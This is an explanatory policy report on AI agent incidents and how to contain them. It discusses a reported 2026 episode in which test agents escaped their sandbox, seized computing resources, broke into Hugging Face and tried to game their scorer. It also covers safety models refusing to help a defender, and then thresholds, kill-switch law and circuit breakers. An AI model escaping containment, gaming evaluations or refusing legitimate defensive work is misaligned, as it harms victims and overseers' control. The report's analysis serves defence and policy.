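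Axios did not name these insiders, say how many there were or define a major event. OpenAI told Axios that it ran exercises on a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti* reports that Anthropic declined to comment but published an article on October 12 warning that AI might be only months from copying itself across the internet in a way nobody could stop.

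Insiders know things outsiders don't, such as what unreleased models can do and which incidents companies have kept quiet, but they also have interests at stake. The companies believe no regulation can pass now, and they want to shape the laws Congress would turn to after a first disaster. Predicting a disaster soon makes that lobbying seem more urgent, and it could also lead the public to see the disaster as unavoidable even if one company was at fault.

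Axios reported that a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations that included reported breaches at two banks. CrowdStrike said the hacker stole data on tens of thousands of customers and asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. This is closer to the worst cases than a break-in at a statistics portal, but Axios mentions no stolen money, altered balances or interrupted payments. The case is therefore stronger evidence that AI is being misused against banks than that such misuse could be catastrophic.

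### Whether a swarm could take over the internet

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Axios that the idea of a malicious swarm was "far-fetched". He said people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to state their assumptions or show how an idea would become reality. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's warning, which omits the intermediate steps. The criticism doesn't show that those steps are impossible, but the person making the prediction should supply them.

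Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, told Sabin that a single takeover of the internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running the agents. An ordinary botnet runs almost for free on hijacked devices, while a swarm needs language models and a lot of computing power. The developer of a commercial model can notice the attackers and cut them off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves.

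Lee's argument has two gaps. Agents might steal the computing power, and in July some did take control of an OpenAI research cluster. They might also be needed only at the start, to find weaknesses and write malicious software that then spreads without a language model. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif, a security firm, used AI to help build a worm that could spread from one WeChat account to the next without the victims clicking on anything.

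Dhamani's point is harder to answer, but an attacker could do enormous damage without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, thought persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 makes this believable, since it accidentally cost the largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion. A takeover of the internet by September 2027 seems very unlikely, while a loss in the tens of billions through a shared supplier requires far fewer assumptions. Amodei's hundreds of billions fall somewhere between these two scenarios.

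### What the word "rogue" implies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the use of "rogue" and "loss of human control" to describe the Hugging Face attack. According to Common Dreams, she wrote on X the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility that these terms encourage groupthink, because many people cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training). On this view, OpenAI told its models to do a task, gave them the tools and rewarded the wrong thing. She added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes.

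Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. Critics like her worry that companies will avoid responsibility by presenting their own poor security as a machine's decision.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Over thousands of steps, the system can drift towards a garbled version of its original goal, as in a game of telephone. Newport therefore expects such systems to behave unpredictably and do real damage. He blames companies for connecting them to powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised, and says most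 other AI systems are predictable and controllable.

He also distrusts the agents' written reasoning. Models sometimes invent plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they tend to imitate science fiction when a prompt mentions that they are AI. A sinister remark in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of a plot. This is a good reason to be cautious about the motives that Wijk and colleagues inferred from transcripts, but the evidence for the break-in itself does not depend on those transcripts, because Hugging Face detected it on its own servers.

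The comparison with the game of telephone fits the July attack less well. The agents did leave their assigned task, but many then spent days pursuing the same aim of finding out how the scorer worked. Newport also corrected his account on September 1. He had described the swarm as a standard way of splitting one agent's work into smaller pieces, but METR's findings implied that many hundreds of separate agents had been communicating. He added that their cooperation might still have been somewhat predictable, because OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate.

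Khlaaf and Newport may be right about the cause, but that would not make the potential harm any smaller. An agent with a badly designed reward could empty an account as thoroughly as one with a secret plan. The cause matters more for prevention than for severity. Newport wants a person to work with a hacking model in conversation, and he wants companies to be strictly liable for damage by unsupervised agents. Both measures could make undirected attacks less likely, but they would not stop a criminal who runs an open model.

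### Better defences and faster attackers

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, saw no cause for panic. He told the Associated Press, in a July 2026 story on WTOP, that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let language models attack systems also let them analyse threats and build defences. He also said that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that its investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

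Whether defence keeps up with attack depends on how much AI helps each side. If AI lets criminals attempt ten times as many break-ins, better defences would have to cut the success rate of each attempt by 90% to keep the number of successful break-ins the same. A cut of only 80% would let that number double. Nobody has measured either effect for banks.

Defenders also need access to good models when an attack comes. Leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack because of their safety rules, so the company used a Chinese one. This supports Thickstun's claim that AI is useful for defence, but it also shows that safeguards, which attackers remove, can hinder defenders.

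Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the attack, was much more worried about the pace of change. He told the Los Angeles Times in July that AI systems were improving very rapidly and that the incidents possible in one, two or three years might be "way, way, way, way, way more extreme", but he gave no figures. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, it would increase 34-fold in two years. The damage models could do would not necessarily grow as much, because it also depends on what they can reach and whether anyone has improved the defences.

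### Likelihood, severity and forecasts that can be checked

Greenblatt and Thickstun could both be right, because Thickstun was talking mainly about how often attacks succeed and Greenblatt about how bad they could become. Better defences might make successful attacks rarer, while more capable agents make the few successes far worse.

Two people can agree on the average loss but disagree about how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Someone who sees a 1% chance of a $300 billion loss and someone who sees a 30% chance of a $10 billion loss both expect an average loss of $3 billion. The first would want to know whether governments could keep payments running through a national emergency, while the second would probably start by examining suppliers' update procedures.

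Different evidence would help with each kind of disagreement.

| Disputed point | Mainly about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents attack outside their task when safeguards are on | Likelihood | Rates from ordinary commercial use, including blocked attempts |
| Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers | Likelihood | Attempted and successful break-ins at banks over several years |
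| Whether one intrusion can spread through a shared supplier | Severity | Tests on realistic copies of suppliers' systems, with active defenders |
| Whether more capable agents do more damage | Severity | Losses from comparable incidents involving successive models |

Forecasts would be more useful if they had resolution criteria, which are rules agreed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. The insiders' "major event" has none, and neither does Amodei's "taking over". The Delphi study has a deadline and some numerical thresholds, but no agreed judge to decide in 2030 whether AI caused a particular loss.

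Saeri and colleagues compare their Delphi study's results with forecasting tournaments, which put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since the tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths and the Delphi study set it at one million. Forecasts of deaths on the tournaments' scale are of little use to a bank planning for a week without payments, although such deaths would be easy to verify.

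A more useful question would be whether a single intrusion, carried out mainly by AI agents, will cause more than $10 billion in losses by September 12, 2027, the end of Amodei's period. A named body would have to estimate the loss, and investigators would have to confirm the agents' role from activity logs. Without that confirmation, both sides could have claimed to be right in November 2026, when some of the disruption that insiders had predicted, including late transactions at a large bank, arrived about five weeks after the Axios article. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The official explanations were the ordinary technical faults described earlier.

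## How threat models become containment requirements

To decide what its agent may do, a bank needs a threat model and a view on which outcomes it must guard against in advance. It doesn't have to settle whether Amodei or his critics are right. If the worst credible outcome is severe and irreversible, the limits have to be in place before the agent acts.

### From a threat model to a rule

Take the small bank whose agent pays suppliers' invoices overnight. Its threat model might be that the agent, through error or undirected action, uses its payment credential to send out money the bank cannot recover. The worst credible night costs $3 million. Suppose a tighter cap on the night's total would prevent that loss but cost the bank $100 a night in staff time and late payments. The cap is worth having if

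p > c ÷ L

where *p* is the chance of the large loss on any night, *c* is the nightly cost of the limit, and *L* is the loss it prevents. Here the break-even chance is one in 30,000.

The bank cannot practically find out whether the real chance is lower than that. After *n* independent nights without the loss, it can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so it would need about 90,000 clean nights, or almost 250 years, to show that the cap was unnecessary. The bank can watch small, frequent losses for a year and adjust, but for rare, severe losses it has to base the decision on the size of the loss.

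*L* is also lower when an action can be reversed, which isn't possible with a missile launch. If the bank could recall 90% of the money, *L* would fall to $300,000 and the break-even chance would rise to one in 3,000.

If left unchecked, this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, because someone can always imagine a larger loss. It has to be limited to credible losses, as it is in the airlines' method for rating near misses. Rule writers also have to set a numerical threshold, and they have chosen very different ones.

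### Damage thresholds in law and company policy

OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature first set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law close to California's.

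| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Money | Infrastructure | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate criterion | Yes, since OpenAI uses it to plan for harm that has not happened |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber level | None needed | None needed | Ability to attack many well-defended critical systems without human help | Yes, since ability alone is enough |
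| California SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No separate criterion | Partly, if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | Serious and irreversible disruption | No |

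The figures differ so much partly because they trigger different duties. Under the EU threshold, a company must report harm once it is serious enough. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to decide which dangers to prepare for. California uses its figures for planning, and requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Those developers must also report anything on a separate list of "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours.

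California's definition could exclude some large financial losses. The damage must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. A trading agent that lost $2 billion through an ordinary error might not qualify. A long payment outage might not qualify either, because lost sales are not obviously lost property. The Bangladesh Bank theft would have fallen just short of the threshold even if the thieves had received all $951 million they requested.

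The laws apply even less to armed forces. The EU act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's law excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It might still have been reportable in California because the agents tried to fool OpenAI's scorer, but the law covers such deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did in this case is debatable.

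OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to the reasoning in the bank example. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at High, the level below, and during development as well for a model at Critical. Requiring them during development is right for an agent that might break out of an internal test. But the rule works only if the company measures the model's ability correctly and in time, and the UK AI Security Institute had expected no model released in 2026 to get through its hardest cyber range.

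### Counting a broken assurance as an incident

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system. The case would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, so this threshold would not require a death toll or a capability score.

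The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the system and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega modelled the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where regulators also collect reports of events that occur before any harm is done.

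If OpenAI had claimed that agents in its training environments could not reach the internet, a rule like this would have made the May 26 escape reportable more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems that the public can use, and most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Ortega notes that developers could, in principle, write such cases for internal use as well, and after 2026 that extension looks more important than the original proposal.

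The weak point is that the developer writes the claims and can make them vague. "Agents cannot reach the internet" is easy to disprove, but "risks from internet access are acceptable" might be almost impossible to disprove, so the agency would need the power to reject a vague case.

### Apollo's limits on context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues, whose three degrees of loss of control were described earlier, doubt that capability thresholds can do the job yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, and how much of each would be dangerous. The team therefore concentrates on three things that people can set for any model:

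- deployment context, which is the agent's intended use and the environment it works in
- affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection
- permissions, which are its authorisations to use them

Stix and colleagues define a high-stakes context as one where a malfunction can be expected to do severe damage, and where complexity and a lack of time make it more likely to cascade. They list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as candidates. A model in an army's targeting system would be in a high-stakes context, but one the army uses to transliterate old documents would not. Their literature review supplied only two detailed scenarios each for infrastructure and the military, which is limited evidence, but the definition makes sense without them. A bank's payment agent would meet it, and an agent that answers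 questions about opening hours probably would not.

The organisation then reviews the agent's access, asking how a failure could spread to connected systems, whether the task needs each affordance, and what else that affordance would make possible. It cuts permissions to the minimum and weighs the convenience of less human oversight against the risk. It also considers that a future system could persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more permissions. Stix and colleagues want organisations to repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

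The review might conclude that the bank's invoice agent needs to pay existing suppliers but not to add new ones. With that restriction, the agent could still send out $3 million on its worst night, but the money would go to firms the bank knows. Most of them would return it, making the loss largely reversible.

Some uses fail the review whatever their benefits or safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) gives direct control of nuclear weapons as an example. It also says that organisations should be prepared to forgo other deployments if the risk is unacceptable, and should state in advance which deployments they would accept. It does not settle harder military cases, such as an agent that summarises warnings for a commander but has no control over weapons.

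These limits govern what people give an agent, but the agents of 2026 found credentials and connections that nobody had given them. Apollo Research foresees systems that expand their own access, and also recommends monitoring and technical controls. It argues that malfunctions would still happen if researchers solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), so the limits would remain useful. Minimum permissions reduce the damage an agent can do through its ordinary tools, but a bank still has to plan for an agent that looks for other tools.

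### The American practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) made that assumption explicit in ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They write "SI" for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

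A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes misuse, including cases in which an attacker plants a malicious instruction for the agent to read. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

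Neither definition requires damage. The agent that used a colleague's password to open a bank's ledger would probably qualify, although the incident rates as negligible on the MIT harm scale. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery.

| Stage | What the agencies ask of developers |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents the least access they need, restrict network connections to an approved list, build ways to stop agents quickly, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk |
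| Detect | Define each agent's limits, monitor several layers of the system, and keep monitors and logs out of agents' reach |
| Respond | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, revoke credentials they accessed, and preserve the evidence |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Tell the organisations affected, meet legal duties, and share incidents and near misses with the government |

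The recovery stage addresses the mistake OpenAI made in July, when it resumed testing two days after finding the takeover of its software server. Replaying the incident against the new controls, as the agencies recommend, might have exposed the message board and would at least have given the company a reason to delay further testing.

The practices are voluntary and carry no penalties. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That seems likely in the United States, where courts often consider official guidance in negligence cases. The practices would then have their legal effect mainly after somebody had suffered a loss.

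CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, said the guidance was aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. It therefore only marginally covers a bank that uses a commercial agent, and doesn't cover a bank that someone else's agent breaks into. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, criticises this gap in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. He also objects that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent acts through. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection is sound because the victim usually has no access to the agent's transcript and has to rely on its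 own logs.

In May, participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and that methods for revoking the agent's credentials need more work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incidents and write more on agents. Eurasia Review argues that countries also need comparable near-miss reports that state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed.

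### Circuit breakers, escalation and three classes of restriction

The practices mostly concern incidents that one company can stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers a much worse case, in which AI systems are already outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult. It divides containment into two kinds.

Circuit breakers are automatic, set up in advance and easy to reset. They suit accidents, such as trading agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, because separating the agents ends the problem. Stock exchanges, electricity grids and nuclear reactors already have equivalents. Escalatory measures suit a system that works against the people trying to stop it. Officials authorise each step deliberately, and more severe steps need approval from higher levels of government. Each step stays in place until officials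 have verified that the threat is gone.

Each kind then has three classes, according to how much infrastructure the authorities would have to restrict.

| Class | Restriction justified | Circuit breakers | Escalatory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a single data centre | Automatic off switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1 | Significant limits on networks or computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
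| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

The Hugging Face attack would justify a Class 0 response at most, since OpenAI could end it by stopping its own test. A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent loss of human power over the future, a threshold no bank theft would come close to meeting.

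Gruetzemacher suggests that a containment class becomes justified when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the containment would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but it can make officials wait too long. Suppose that shutting down a group of data centres would cost $2 billion. An agent has done $50 million of damage so far, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it will do $100 billion more if nobody intervenes. The expected cost of waiting is $10 billion, five times the cost of the shutdown. Officials should compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage it would prevent, although nobody knows how to estimate the probability that this comparison requires.

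Choosing between the two kinds of response is also hard. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary. Outside investigators needed six days with OpenAI's transcripts to form a view of the July agents' motives. A bank under attack could not wait that long, which favours automatic limits that work regardless of the agent's aims.

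### Emergency plans and the AI Kill Switch Act

A government needs plans and legal powers before it can contain an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), argues for comprehensive emergency protocols and focuses on failures of human oversight that could disrupt essential services. Gruetzemacher summarises its emphasis as readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Gruetzemacher also cites RAND work by Michael Vermeer, which considers last resorts such as shutting down the internet and finds that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult.

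Officials can look for gaps in such plans through tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an invented emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology, which proposed the warning levels described earlier, held tabletop exercises in 2025. Participants in NIST's workshop discussed exercises built around agent failures. An exercise can reveal, for example, that nobody knows whom to call at a cloud company on a Sunday, but it can't show that a shutdown would work.

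A bill in the US House of Representatives would give the government a formal power to order an AI shutdown. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

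Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would have to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their models, and the homeland security secretary could order them to use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Unintended AI conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage could trigger an order. Some conduct could trigger one even if it caused no damage, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or ignoring instructions in critical infrastructure. These triggers make the bill much more useful for preventing harm than the dollar threshold alone would.

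Its scope is narrower. As Anadolu Agency describes it, the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, the company offers it to outside users, and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI earned nothing from the internal model that most of the July agents ran on, so the law might not cover those agents unless its final wording includes such models. The law would also do little about an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computers, because the developer could not switch the model off.

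Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that fines under the act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and do no more.

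The first objection is persuasive for fast incidents, because a secretary who must consult two other officials before issuing an order will not stop a theft that takes minutes. The objection is weaker when an agent keeps its access for days, as the July agents did. The second objection applies to any minimum standard and has to be weighed against what companies do without one. Before July, competition on safety had not led OpenAI to isolate its test agents properly.

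### Whether people can revoke an agent's authority in time

A legal power to stop an agent is useless if the harm comes first. For defence systems, a good test before deployment is therefore whether operators can revoke the agent's authority and repair the effects in time. In symbols, the system passes if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T

where *t₁* is the time to notice the problem, *t₂* the time to decide, *t₃* the time to revoke the agent's access, *t₄* the time to repair the effects, and *T* the time before the harm becomes irreversible.

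Suppose a logistics agent wrongly cancels fuel deliveries to a brigade that has 72 hours of fuel left. Officers notice after 36 hours, take two hours to decide what to do, one to revoke the agent's access and 30 to deliver the fuel. The fuel arrives after 69 hours, with three hours to spare. If the officers noticed six hours later, the brigade would run out before the delivery arrived. Faster revocation could save at most an hour, while a daily check of the fuel records could save 12 hours or more.

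In air defence, *T* may be a few seconds, so no human intervention after the agent acts can pass the test. The agent has to be limited before it acts, for example by letting it identify aircraft but not fire. The same is true of large payments that are final once they settle. Revoking the agent's credential can prevent further payments but can't recover one that has settled, so capping the size of each payment matters more than being able to shut the agent off quickly.

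Operators would have to run the test as an unannounced drill with the staff who would be on duty. They should also check that the agent has no other access, because cancelling one credential within a minute achieves little if the agent has already found others.

### The costs of containment

Switching off an agent also stops the work it was doing. If a large bank relied on an AI system to send its payments, a regulator that ordered it shut down could cause the same outage the New York Fed modelled as a cyberattack. Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers should fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if the breaker stops working. That is sensible for a trading agent but much harder to accept for a payment system, because a faulty breaker would then stop payments.

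The frequency of false alarms also matters. Suppose an automatic breaker prevents a $200 million loss once every 20 years, saving an average of $10 million a year. If it also trips by mistake twice a year and each stoppage costs $5 million, the bank gains nothing. If staff can switch to an older system that keeps payments moving, each false alarm might cost only $500,000, and the breaker is clearly worthwhile. The Kill Switch Act would let the government require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. For banks, this provision may matter more than the power to shut models down, which receives more attention.

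Backups also make officials more likely to order a shutdown in time. Officials who expect an order to cut off hospitals or wages will hesitate, perhaps for too long. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening food supplies and backup power in advance, and argues that this is politically easier than slowing AI development.

Defenders could also lose a useful tool, as Hugging Face did in July when leading American models refused to help it. An order suspending a widely used model would take it away from every bank that used it to find intruders, but would not affect criminals using open-weight models. The bill would allow an order to restrict only one capability or one group of accounts, which avoids much of this loss. A complete shutdown makes more sense when the model itself is causing the harm.

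Limits set before an agent starts work are usually the least disruptive of these measures. A bank that caps its invoice agent's payments at $20,000 a night loses a little convenience and can raise the cap later.
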